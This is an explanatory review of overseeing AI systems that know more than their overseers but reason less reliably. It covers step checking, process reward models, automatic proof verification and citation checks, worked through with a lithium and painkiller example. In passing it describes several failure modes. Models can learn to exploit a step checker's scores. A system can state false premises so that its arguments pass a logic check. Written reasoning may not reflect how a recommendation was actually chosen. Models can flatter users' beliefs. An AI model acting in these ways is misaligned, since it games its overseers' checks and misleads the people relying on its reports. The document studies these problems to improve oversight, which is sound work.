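# Overseeing AI systems that know more than their overseers but reason less reliably

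## Knowing more and reasoning less reliably

The overseer of an AI system is the person, or the trusted AI model, that must decide whether to accept what the system produces. This is straightforward when the overseer knows more about the subject and reasons more carefully than the system does. Large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text, can state more facts about medicine, law or chemistry than any one person could learn, yet they sometimes draw conclusions from those facts that an attentive layperson can see are mistaken. AI safety researchers call the wider problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors scalable oversight. A system that knows more than its overseer but reasons less reliably is a special case of this problem, and a comparatively hopeful one, because the overseer still has the advantage in reasoning.

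### A worked case

Suppose a man who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks an AI system which painkiller he can use for a sore knee. He has no medical training, and he must decide whether to act on the reply. The system writes out its reasoning as four facts and three inferences:

- Fact 1: The kidneys remove lithium from the body.
- Fact 2: Ibuprofen makes the kidneys remove lithium more slowly.
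- Fact 3: Lithium becomes poisonous at blood levels not far above those that treat the illness.
- Fact 4: Paracetamol (acetaminophen) leaves the removal of lithium more or less unchanged.
- Inference 1, from facts 1 and 2: Regular ibuprofen would raise the level of lithium in his blood.
- Inference 2, from inference 1 and fact 3: Ibuprofen could therefore poison him.
- Inference 3, from fact 4: He can therefore take as much paracetamol as he likes.

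The man cannot confirm any of the four facts from what he knows, but he can see that the conclusion about paracetamol does not follow. A drug that does not affect lithium might still do harm in some other way, and nothing in the answer rules this out. Too much paracetamol damages the liver, but he can reject the inference without knowing that.

Suppose the system had instead written that ibuprofen has no effect on how the kidneys handle lithium, and had concluded that ibuprofen would not change his lithium level. The inference would be valid but the premise false, so if he checked only the logic, he would take the ibuprofen.

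He could also have followed the original answer without looking at it closely. Accepting a system's answer without an independent check is called deference. It is often sensible, and most people treat their pharmacist this way. The alternative is an oversight protocol, a fixed procedure an overseer uses to gather evidence about an output and reach a verdict. One protocol, though a crude one, is to read every inference and reject the answer if any of them fails. Another is to ask the system the same question five times and accept the answer only if all five agree.

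To learn whether a protocol works, experimenters score the overseer's verdicts against ground truth, meaning the correct answer, which they know and hide from the overseer. But the answer they treat as correct may be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of physics solutions by three leading models, closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark of expert-level test questions. It found that the official answer to 16 of them was incorrect or physically impossible. The study later dropped 11 more questions, some of which were ill-posed or contradicted themselves. If an experiment used those 16 official answers as ground truth, an overseer would lose marks for correct verdicts. The risk is greater in harder subjects, because fewer people can notice that the answer key is wrong.

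### The two gaps

The knowledge gap is the difference between the facts a system has access to and those its overseer has. The system's facts include what it learned in training and what it can look up, so a search tool widens the gap if only the system has one and narrows it if the overseer gets one too. The reasoning gap is the difference in how reliably the system and the overseer draw correct conclusions from a given set of facts.

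This is close to the usual meaning of reasoning. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the field, describes human reasoning as drawing conclusions and making decisions from available knowledge. Its definition of a reasoning *failure*, however, includes factual errors as well as lapses of logic. That is reasonable for a survey meant to be complete, but it means an overseer cannot treat a published rate of "reasoning failures" as the rate of mistakes that someone without the facts could catch.

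Either gap can favor either side, which gives four combinations.

| | Overseer reasons more reliably | System reasons more reliably |
|---|---|---|
| **System has more facts** | The lithium case. The overseer can catch a bad inference but has no direct way to catch a false premise. | A specialist proof in front of a non-specialist. Unaided, the overseer can confirm very little, and deference is tempting. |
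| **Overseer has more facts** | Ordinary supervision of a weak assistant. The overseer can check everything and pays only in time. | A clinical team has examined the patient and the system has not. The team can correct the premises but may miss a subtle slip in what the system derives from them. |

The knowledge and reasoning gaps depend on the system, the overseer and the task. A kidney specialist reading the lithium answer has almost no knowledge gap, but the same specialist asking the same model about contract law is back in the top row of the table. The reasoning gap also varies by task, and a model that outperforms its overseer at algebra may do worse than the overseer at reading a diagram.

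### Having a fact, reporting it and reasoning from it

Measurements show that an AI system can know a fact without reporting it truthfully or reasoning correctly from it. An overseer who knows less than the system but reasons more reliably therefore risks error by checking only its logic and trusting its facts, because this approach assumes that a system that knows many facts will state true ones.

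The clearest evidence on reporting comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built for the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* tests factual recall across many professional fields and measures accuracy and hallucination separately. Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. An overall index penalizes wrong guesses.

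The models with the most knowledge have not had the lowest hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis (2025) noted that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the most accurate models at the time, did not lead the overall index because they tended to guess. The small Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 28%, less than a third of theirs. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a more recent set of results, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68%, while Gemini 4 Carbon leads the index and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate. Accuracy and hallucination rate can also change by different amounts from one version of a model to the next. When OpenAI replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, while accuracy rose by only 4 points.

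A short calculation shows what this does to an overseer. Write *a* for accuracy and *h* for the hallucination rate. The system states a false answer on a share (1 − *a*)*h* of all questions, so among the answers it actually gives, the false share is

(1 − *a*)*h* / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*h*).

If a system has an accuracy of 60% and a hallucination rate of 92%, 38% of its stated answers are false. At a hallucination rate of 51%, 25% are false, even though the system has the same facts. These are hard questions, and the rates on everyday facts are presumably much lower, but the overseer has the same difficulty because a recalled fact and a guess can look identical. This kind of test also doesn't detect when a system has the right fact but states another one, for instance to agree with what the user already believes, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

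Checking an answer's logic is worthwhile but never safe on its own, as the lithium answer can illustrate. Suppose each of its four facts is true with probability 0.95, each of its three inferences is sound with probability 0.9, and errors are independent. The whole answer is then free of error 59% of the time (0.95⁴ × 0.9³). If the man rejects every answer with a bad inference and keeps the rest, 81% of the answers he keeps are free of error (0.95⁴). That is a large improvement, but nearly one in five accepted answers still contains at least one false fact, and checking the logic more carefully would not reduce that share.

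### Which kind of mistake the systems make

An overseer can gain more from checking a system's logic when more of the system's errors are inferential. Several groups have labeled errors as factual or inferential, mostly in medicine, and their results do not all agree.

Two of the studies attribute models' errors mainly to missing facts. For *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), eleven doctors reviewed 75 pieces of model reasoning in English, Italian and Spanish, checking separately for mistakes in medical knowledge and in logic. Most of the inconsistencies they saw came from trouble bringing in the relevant clinical information, and comparatively few came from faulty deduction. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labeled individual steps in medical reasoning for factual error, trained a detector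 on them, and let the model look up information and rewrite any step the detector flagged. On one set of medical entrance-exam questions, accuracy for the model Qwen2.5-7B rose from 57% to about 82%. Such a large gain from better facts at the flagged steps suggests that much of the original trouble was factual.

The detector is relevant to the overseer's problem because it works without any medical knowledge. Zhao and colleagues observed that a model's internal activations change more erratically from layer to layer during a factually wrong step than during a correct one, and they trained a small classifier on that pattern. On the exam questions, it caught 86% of Qwen's wrong steps, though only half of the steps it flagged were wrong. An overseer with access to the model's activations can therefore get a weak hint about which facts to look up, but someone who only sees the answer in a chat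 window can't use this method.

Both studies used small models; those in the work by Zhao and colleagues had 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Small models have less room for facts, so one would expect them to make many factual errors. In the PULSE experiment, the models consulted reference material that GPT-5.1 had written separately for each benchmark, which probably helped them more than an ordinary medical library would have.

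The results differ for larger models and for tasks that supply the facts. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026) tests ten models on risk-of-bias assessment, in which reviewers judge whether flaws in a medical trial could have distorted its result. Cochrane, the organization behind many systematic reviews of medical evidence, publishes rules that turn the answers to small questions about a trial into a verdict on each of five domains, so the researchers could identify the step where the models went wrong. Depending on the model, 1% to 32% of cases had wrong answers to the small questions, and 29% to 56% had a faulty step from those answers to a domain verdict.

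They also applied Cochrane's rules mechanically to each model's own answers to the small questions, and compared the results with the verdicts the model had reached by itself. For Qwen3 32B, applying the rules mechanically gave the right verdict 58% of the time, while the model's own judgment was right 35% of the time. In one domain the figures were 80% and 28%, and in another there was practically no difference. In most domains, then, the model's answers to the small questions supported more accurate verdicts than the ones it gave. A layperson with the rulebook could have found many of these errors, as could a very short computer program.

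Stronger models show a milder version of the same weakness. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) compared GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 with two doctors at finding and correcting errors in medical text. Reference material helped the models most when the correction meant replacing one fact with another. The models did worst on errors in patient management, which readers can detect only by following cause and effect across several sentences. Both doctors did well on these errors. Two doctors are a small baseline, and both models are now old, but the pattern fits the other results. As models gain access to more facts, through size or reference material, a larger share of their remaining errors are errors of inference.

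In one well-studied kind of failure, a model's stored knowledge spoils its reasoning. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 altered versions of 25 classic logic puzzles, changing details so that the solutions differ. The river-crossing puzzle can illustrate the idea. A farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river in a boat that carries one of them at a time, which takes seven crossings. If the boat has room for all three, one crossing is enough, and a model that still gives the seven-crossing solution has answered from memory. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that leading models were almost perfect on the original puzzles but clearly worse than people on the altered ones. Prompts that encouraged more structured thinking helped but did not close the gap.

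They then had GPT-4o sort the steps in the models' reasoning by whether the premise and the conclusion were right. A step is a deductive failure if its premise is right but its conclusion is wrong, and a compounded failure if both are wrong. A compounded failure can still be a valid inference from an earlier mistake. They call a right conclusion from a wrong premise fortuitous correctness. Across five small open models, about half of the steps were sound, 25% to 35% were deductive or compounded failures, and fewer than 6% were fortuitously correct. The rest only restated a clue or an earlier finding. These proportions are approximate, since GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 71% of the time.

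The puzzles are an ideal case for an overseer because everything needed to judge the answer is in the question. The knowledge gap hardly matters, and a person who reads the altered wording carefully can see that the stock solution no longer fits. However, the evidence is dated, since the commercial models in the study are from October 2024 to May 2025.

### Where the asymmetry stands in late 2026

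Traps of this sort still exist. In *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026), Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that GPT-5.5 Pro regularly failed one grade-school math question and that some models advised walking to a nearby carwash to get a car cleaned. Burnham also had the impression that such questions were getting harder to find. On SimpleBench, a systematic collection of roughly this type of question, models had come close to the average human score in about a year and a half. Burnham argued more broadly that people testing reasoning can no longer expect a short, text-only, easily graded task to separate models from experts.

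Models still trail people most clearly on visual tasks. Burnham's colleagues laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, labeled them, and asked AI systems to identify the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models scored around 40% on this task, which people seem able to finish in well under half an hour.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, is the most thorough recent measurement. It tested 18 models in November on 544 elementary prompts, arranged in families of four close variants. In one prompt, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to say how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success among several attempts was enough. When a model had to get every variant in a family right across repeated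 attempts, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6%.

The best models can evidently do these tasks but sometimes fail, which is a problem for an overseer who sees one answer and has no reason to ask again. Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with this single-try accuracy can still fail most tasks that have many steps. At 97% accuracy per step, with independent errors, a model would fail more than half of tasks with 23 or more steps.

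This is weaker evidence of a gap in reasoning than the headline figures suggest, because Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects 23%. A model that sees five mugs where there are four starts from a false premise but may still reason correctly from it. Giving the models more time to reason helped far less on these questions than on text, as one would expect if the errors occur before the reasoning starts. An overseer can easily catch such an error by looking at the picture, but would miss it by checking only the logic.

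The scores describe performance on known weak spots. Every family of questions grew from a prompt that at least one of five recent models had failed at least once in four attempts, and the reviewers kept only prompts where a failure would look absurd. Most people can complete the tasks, but not necessarily every time, so an overseer working through hundreds of them would presumably make occasional mistakes too.

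Mathematics gives the opposite result. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. For Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams and spent four and a half hours, with internet access, on 23 of its questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, then the best system on the benchmark, beat the average team but solved fewer questions than the eight teams solved between them. By October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once.

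According to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. OpenAI reports a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, in *GPT-6 Astra*. FrontierMath grades final answers, so these scores do not guarantee that all the working was sound. But no ordinary overseer, and few professional mathematicians, could match them. AI systems have since proved theorems that nobody had proved before, and Epoch AI has turned to problems without a known solution, including 68 open questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

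So AI systems still reason less reliably than their overseers on some tasks but more reliably on others, and this is often true of a single model. The overseer still reasons more reliably about photographs, diagrams and assembly instructions, and probably about some work that applies a professional rulebook to a particular case, though the evidence for the rulebook work comes from models that are no longer the best. In mathematics with a definite answer, the system now both knows more and reasons better. Short written arguments like the lithium answer fall somewhere in between. A leading model is now less likely to make a mistake as obvious as the one about paracetamol, but the man would find a false statement about ibuprofen as hard to detect as before.

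## Checking reasoning steps

An overseer who knows less than a system but reasons more reliably can use that advantage most directly through step checking, which means judging each inference in a written argument rather than judging only the conclusion. The man in the lithium example did this when he rejected the inference about paracetamol. AI researchers have built step checking into training methods and automatic proof checkers, and their experiments give some idea of which errors it catches and which it misses.

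### The procedure

A step check has five parts:

1. Split the argument into steps that each make one claim.
2. Mark each step as a premise, which the argument takes as given, or an inference, which should follow from earlier steps.
3. Judge each inference on the assumption that everything before it is true.
4. Find the first step that fails.
5. Combine the judgments into a verdict on the whole argument.

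The four facts in the lithium answer are premises, and the first faulty step is the one from "paracetamol leaves lithium alone" to "he can take as much as he likes".

In *LSR-Ben*, a benchmark for automatic step checkers, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask only for the number of the first faulty step. They reason that once a later step relies on a false conclusion, it is difficult to say whether that step is also at fault.

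The first error may not be the one that matters, though. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) observed that model-written proofs often contain minor slips before a fatal error. They therefore had experts with doctoral-level training mark each proof to the end and separate fatal errors from recoverable ones, such as a slip in notation. An overseer who stops reading at the first slip risks either rejecting a proof that needs only a small repair or missing a fatal error further down.

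### What a careful reader gains

Suppose a system writes arguments of 20 steps, and each step is wrong with probability 5%. A reader catches 80% of the faulty steps and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones, and rejects any argument with a flagged step. Write *n* for the number of steps, *e* for the error rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the rate of false alarms. Then:

- The share of arguments that are sound is (1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.
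- The share the reader accepts is [(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*(1 − *c*)]ⁿ = 0.941²⁰, or about 30%.
- The share of accepted arguments that are sound is [(1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]ⁿ divided by the share accepted, which is 0.931²⁰ / 0.941²⁰, or about 81%.

With 20 steps, checking more than doubles the proportion of sound arguments among those the reader accepts, but the reader also rejects a third of the sound ones (1 − 0.98²⁰). The results are much worse for longer arguments. With 100 steps and the same rates, only 34% of the accepted arguments are sound, and the reader accepts about one argument in 440.

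The formulas assume that errors occur independently at each step and that the reader's chance of catching one error does not depend on the others. Neither assumption is quite true. Errors cluster when a system has misunderstood the question, and a reader's misses often share a cause. The shared causes matter more in practice, because they determine whether reading again helps. If the misses are random lapses of attention, a second reading raises the catch rate to 96%. A reader who rejects every argument flagged in either reading then accepts 17% of the arguments, and 96% of those are sound. If the reader misses errors because they concern facts the reader doesn't know, the reader will miss the same errors again.

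### Rewarding steps and rewarding answers

Step checking is also a way to train AI models. Outcome supervision rewards a model when its final answer is right, while process supervision rewards it for each sound step. The reward usually comes from a second model, the reward model. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) formally defines two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model takes a question and a complete response, and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model automates step checking. It takes the question, the steps so far and the next step, and estimates the probability that the next step is correct.

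Outcome rewards are easy to assign when a computer can check the answer, but they do not show which step caused a success or failure, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They also reward solutions in which two mistakes cancel out.

In the classic comparison, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model. They trained three series of reward models on identical sets of these solutions, changing only the labels. The first series learned from a label on every step, the second from a single label on the whole solution, and the third from a check of the final answer. A large process reward model stood in for human labelers and supplied both the step labels and the whole-solution labels. Step labels gave significantly better results at every amount of data. Whole-solution labels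 also beat answer checking, because some solutions reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Lightman and colleagues thought their competition problems probably exaggerated this weakness of answer checking, so they regarded whole-solution labels as the fairer comparison for step labels.

They also released 800,000 human judgments of individual steps, and their process-supervised model solved 78% of its test questions, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). Human labels on that scale are expensive, and much of the later work has been on finding substitutes. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several, including Math-Shepherd, which has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. LeanPRM itself takes its labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and uses them to train a checker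 that reads only ordinary prose.

Step labels may not be necessary. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model judges each step and then the whole solution, and is rewarded only if it is right about the final outcome. Judging the steps well helps it judge the outcome, so it improves at both. With about 3,200 labeled solutions, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in mathematical solutions. It scored higher than prompted versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.7 Opus, but lower than OpenAI's much older o1-mini.

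Rewarding individual steps still seems to help when models learn longer tasks. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent trained with process rewards reached 79% on one benchmark and outperformed an agent trained on outcomes alone, which stopped improving after about 200 training steps. But reward models have flaws, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on a step checker's scores can learn to exploit those scores without reasoning any better. An overseer who has rewarded a system for passing one step check would be wise to use a different check when deciding whether to accept its output.

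### Automatic checks of difficult proofs

Mathematical proofs suit step checking because a proof is meant to set out all the reasoning its conclusion depends on. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested whether a model finds more errors when it has to justify every step. The model wrote out each step in full, listing what it used from the proof, what it took from outside and what it treated as trivial. Every outside theorem needed a proof or a precise source. The model could mark a step as flawed only if it identified a definite mistake, and it then had to re-examine the objection. It accepted a proof once it had verified every step, and rejected one if it confirmed a flaw or made no progress in five consecutive attempts.

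Sun tested the checks on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a collection of research problems for testing AI systems. The strict check rejected all 10 invalid proofs, but it also rejected 3 of the 11 valid ones. A simpler check, in which the same model read one sentence at a time without the rules about sources, wrongly accepted one proof and wrongly rejected two. Both checks judged 18 of the 21 proofs correctly, compared with 16 when GPT-5.4 judged each proof as a whole. The strict check made one fewer wrong acceptance and one more wrong rejection than the simpler one, which is little evidence of a real difference with so few proofs. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when told only to look for flaws, but Sun suspects it had seen published discussion of the problems.

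The wrongly rejected proofs relied on conventions that specialists leave unstated. One proof needed a certain group to be linear, which specialists take for granted but the model did not assume. The knowledge gap can therefore cause false alarms as well as missed errors.

Long proofs are also hard to check because a claim and its later misuse may be pages apart. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites the proof as self-contained modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it depends on are correct, and a further model call determines which of the reported errors are serious. In one competition proof, an early result was that a set *S* cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this as if all the nonzero members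 of *S* had the same sign, which does not follow, since *S* could be {1, −2}. The rewritten module put the two statements side by side, and the checker caught the mistake.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the modular method on 16 AI-written First Proof solutions containing 24 errors that expert referees had described. In a single run it found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for an ordinary check of the whole proof, and about three quarters of the errors each method flagged were real. They also tested both methods on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected errors. After eight runs, both missed roughly 40% of the known errors, although the modular method did somewhat better. That experiment used GPT-5.4 mini, and a stronger model would presumably miss fewer.

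### Checking before an expert reads

An automatic check can be useful without being reliable enough to replace an expert. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, consider a case where AI systems produce far more candidate solutions than experts can read, and very few are valid. Losing a valid solution is costly, so they fix the share of valid solutions the checker may wrongly reject and try to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit. If *p* is the share of candidates that are valid, *q* the share of valid ones rejected and *r* the share of invalid ones rejected, an expert reads on average

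1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*) / (*p*(1 − *q*))

candidates for each valid solution found.

OSVerify separates finding errors from confirming them. One part reads the solution as a whole and in progressively smaller pieces, and proposes possible errors. Another decides whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The idea is that checking a specific proposed error is easier than searching a whole argument for something wrong. OSVerify was compared with voting, in which a model judges the whole solution 16 times. On research-level problems, when each method could reject at most 5% of valid solutions, OSVerify rejected 58% of invalid solutions and voting rejected 36%. If one candidate in 20 is valid, an expert reads about 9 candidates per valid solution with OSVerify and about 14 with voting.

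Across Nie and colleagues' benchmarks, OSVerify cut the number of invalid solutions an expert would have to read by 46% on average, and by 57% after they further trained the part that confirms errors. They used weaker models to imitate a checker facing problems it could not reliably solve. They set the rejection thresholds on the same problems they used for testing, so the savings would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones. With the strongest models, OSVerify found mistakes, which experts confirmed, in all 11 of the OpenAI mathematics preprints they examined. The main results still held after the mistakes were corrected.

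A checker can also approve an answer or decline to give a verdict, which suits an overseer who would rather have no answer than a wrong one. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested this with small open models. They used *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026), a system that rewrites an answer as a chain of steps, each with a stated justification, and certifies it only if model judges accept the chain. On graduate-level science questions, 56% of the initial answers were right. Of the certified answers, 88% were right, but the system certified only 35% of attempts. On competition mathematics, 49% of the initial answers and 95% of the certified answers were right, though there were only 19 certificates.

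Gupta and colleagues tested a simpler approach that used about as much output. They had the model answer each science question eight times and kept the 35 questions with the most agreement. Of those answers, 83% were right, 5 points below the more complex approach, a difference well within the uncertainty. Declining to answer was also an unreliable sign of bad reasoning. In one diagnostic run, 52 of 88 completed problems failed because the system couldn't put the answer into the required form, and no judge evaluated them.

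### Finding an error and naming it

Someone can reject a bad argument for the wrong reason, and a test that scores only the verdict counts this as a success. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents long solutions in which experts marked the errors, so that tests can measure both whether someone rejects a flawed solution and whether they identify what is wrong with it. The solutions cover medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with strict grammar.

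The annotation took considerable effort. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question. Recchia and colleagues set aside 97 of 319 questions because neither clinician had reached the official answer. For the science questions, experts revised flawed solutions so that the errors would fool even a non-expert with internet access.

The table compares the best model with human experts. The first two columns of figures show how well they distinguish sound text from flawed text, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the last two show the share of flaws they described correctly.

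| Material | Spotting: model | Spotting: experts | Naming: model | Naming: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult medical questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery, sentence by sentence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Such arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | – | – | 40% | 26% |

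The models, which date from late 2024 to mid-2025, already matched or beat the experts on much of this material. The medical baseline is a single clinician, so that comparison makes the model look better than it should. The last row is the most relevant to an overseer. Both people and models have trouble spotting bad reasons when the conclusion is right, although the experts also agreed poorly with each other about what was wrong in these arguments.

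More recent models also spot invalid proofs more often than they correctly explain what is wrong with them. In a test on 888 AI-written proofs, Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, on its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of the invalid proofs. When its reasons also had to match the experts' analysis, the figure fell to 55%. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of valid proofs but rejected only 38% of invalid ones. A much smaller model did better after training on about 2,000 expert annotations and a set of repaired proofs. It was tested on 94 proofs kept out of training and accepted a proof only if all eight of its readings found it valid. Under this rule, it accepted 79% of valid proofs and rejected 85% of invalid ones.

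### A false fact inside a valid argument

The main weakness of step checking, for an overseer who lacks the facts, is that it misses false premises, such as the claim about ibuprofen in the lithium example. A false premise can even make an invalid inference valid. Suppose the system had added a fifth premise to its original answer, that no dose of paracetamol is harmful. It would then follow that the man can take as much as he likes. The advice would be as dangerous as before, but every inference would pass his check, because the mistake would now be in a premise, which he can't judge.

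A system can make almost any bad inference valid by stating the missing premise as a fact. A system trained to satisfy a logic checker could learn to do this without intending to deceive, because arguments with the added premise would earn more reward.

Suppose that, in the earlier calculation, 5 of the 20 steps are premises the reader has to take on trust, and the error rate is still 5% for every step. The share of accepted arguments that are sound drops from 81% to 66%. Even if the reader judged the other 15 steps perfectly, the share would still be only 77% (0.95⁵).

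*LSR-Ben* measures this weakness in automatic checkers. It contains 3,595 model-written solutions to problems in science and logic, and human annotators marked and classified the first error in each flawed solution. A knowledge error is a false fact from outside the problem, and a logical error is a conclusion that does not follow. Sun and colleagues found that the four best process reward models missed 67% of knowledge errors and 51% of logical errors on average. Four large general-purpose models missed 29% and 25%, respectively. The larger models presumably did better on knowledge errors partly because they have more factual knowledge. Two of the four process reward models were also trained only on mathematics, which may explain some of the difference.

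The general-purpose models' sensitivity to errors also led to false alarms. GPT-5.5 missed only 16% of the knowledge errors, but in another 34% of the solutions containing them, it marked a correct step as wrong before it reached the faulty one.

False premises can get past a checker in research mathematics too. Two of the invalid proofs in Sun's collection presented false mathematics in rigorous form, in areas the model did not know well, and the whole-proof check accepted them. The strict check caught both. It required a proof or a source for every outside claim and could search for one online, which gave it an advantage over checking logic alone.

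Many premises are never written down. When the judges in the study by Gupta and colleagues rejected a chain of reasoning, 44% of their complaints concerned hidden premises, 25% misapplied theorems, 15% invented citations and 11% arithmetic. A step check can reveal a hidden premise, because a reader who asks why an inference follows will notice that something is missing. Someone still has to find out whether the missing premise is true. On the science questions, 96% of the answers that *Theoria* certified without adding a premise were right, compared with 78% of those where it had recorded an extra convention to make a step work. The two groups contain different questions, so the added premises may not account for the whole difference. For a layperson, the most useful result of a step check may be a short list of facts to look up.

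### What the steps leave out

An argument can also mislead by leaving something out, even if its premises are true and its inferences are valid. Suppose the system tells the man that paracetamol at the usual dose is safe for most adults and does not affect lithium, and concludes that it is a reasonable choice for his knee. This is sensible advice unless he is already taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. Checking the steps would not reveal this problem, because none of them is wrong. He would have to ask what else could change the conclusion, and he lacks the knowledge to answer.

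In a proof, an omission usually appears as a missing case or an unproved claim, and checkers are poor at noticing those as well. Among the 112 invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 accepted, Kong and colleagues attributed 22% to structural errors, which include incomplete arguments. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) saw one reason for this: models often supplied the missing justification themselves and then approved the proof. They made use of this tendency by asking a model to repair the proof first, and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

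Reading more closely does not solve the problem and can make other judgments worse. A prompt that required strict step-by-step grading made models reject many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that the models lost sight of the overall structure, which would have explained apparent gaps. A proof may also establish the wrong statement without any faulty steps, so Barkallah and colleagues had their checker compare the theorem with the original question before checking the proof.

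### Steps that did not produce the answer

The written steps may also have little to do with how the system reached its answer. Recchia and colleagues note that a model may rely on patterns it cannot put into words, and that training it to persuade a judge could push it toward whichever answer is easiest to defend. In *Theoria*, by design, one model answers the question and a later stage writes the chain of steps that the judges see.

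Such a chain can be unsound even when its answer is right. Gupta and colleagues had other AI models audit the certified chains without the answer key. These auditors accepted 61% to 68% of the chains, depending on how the researchers combined their verdicts, although 88% of the answers were correct. No human expert checked the verdicts, so some of the rejected chains may have been sound.

If a mathematical proof's premises are true and its inferences valid, the theorem holds, however the system found it. How the system reached its answer matters more when the steps are a selection of reasons for a recommendation. Suppose a man who takes lithium asks for a painkiller, and the system recommends one brand of paracetamol because its operator has a contract with the manufacturer. It then writes that this brand is cheap, widely available and safe with lithium. All of this may be true, and the man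 would find nothing wrong with the steps. But if he took them as an account of how the system chooses, he would wrongly expect it to recommend a different brand when a cheaper one came along.

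## Checking claims against cited sources

Citation verification means checking whether a cited source exists and supports the claim attached to it. Step checking leaves the man who takes lithium with facts he cannot judge, such as the false claim about ibuprofen. If the system links that claim to a page of drug information, he can check whether the page supports it, which takes only careful reading.

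An overseer who checks a claim against its cited source still has to trust that source. Trusting a medicines regulator instead of the AI system is probably an improvement, but trusting an anonymous forum post gains the overseer almost nothing.

### What has to hold

A citation is good evidence for a claim only if five conditions hold, listed here from easiest to hardest for a lay reader to check.

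| Stage | What has to hold | Can a lay reader check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The source is real, and the reference leads to it. | Yes, with a search engine or a library catalog. |
| Relevance | The source deals with the subject of the claim. | Yes. |
| Support | The source contains the claim, with the same numbers and conditions. | Usually, if the full text is open and the language is plain. |
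| Reliability | The source is itself good evidence. | In part. The publisher and date are easy to find, but flaws in a study's methods are not. |
| Selection | The system did not pass over good sources that disagree. | Rarely, because the reader would have to search the literature and weigh it. |

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, similarly distinguishes whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's purpose. It warns that citations as usually displayed often show only whether the source exists, and that readers may lack the time, database access or background to check the rest.

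Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more care than it seems to. Suppose a system claims that ibuprofen does not affect lithium, and cites a page reporting that a single ibuprofen tablet did not change lithium levels in healthy young volunteers. A reader can see that the system left out "single" and "healthy", but may not realize how much those words matter to someone who takes lithium every day and plans to take ibuprofen for weeks.

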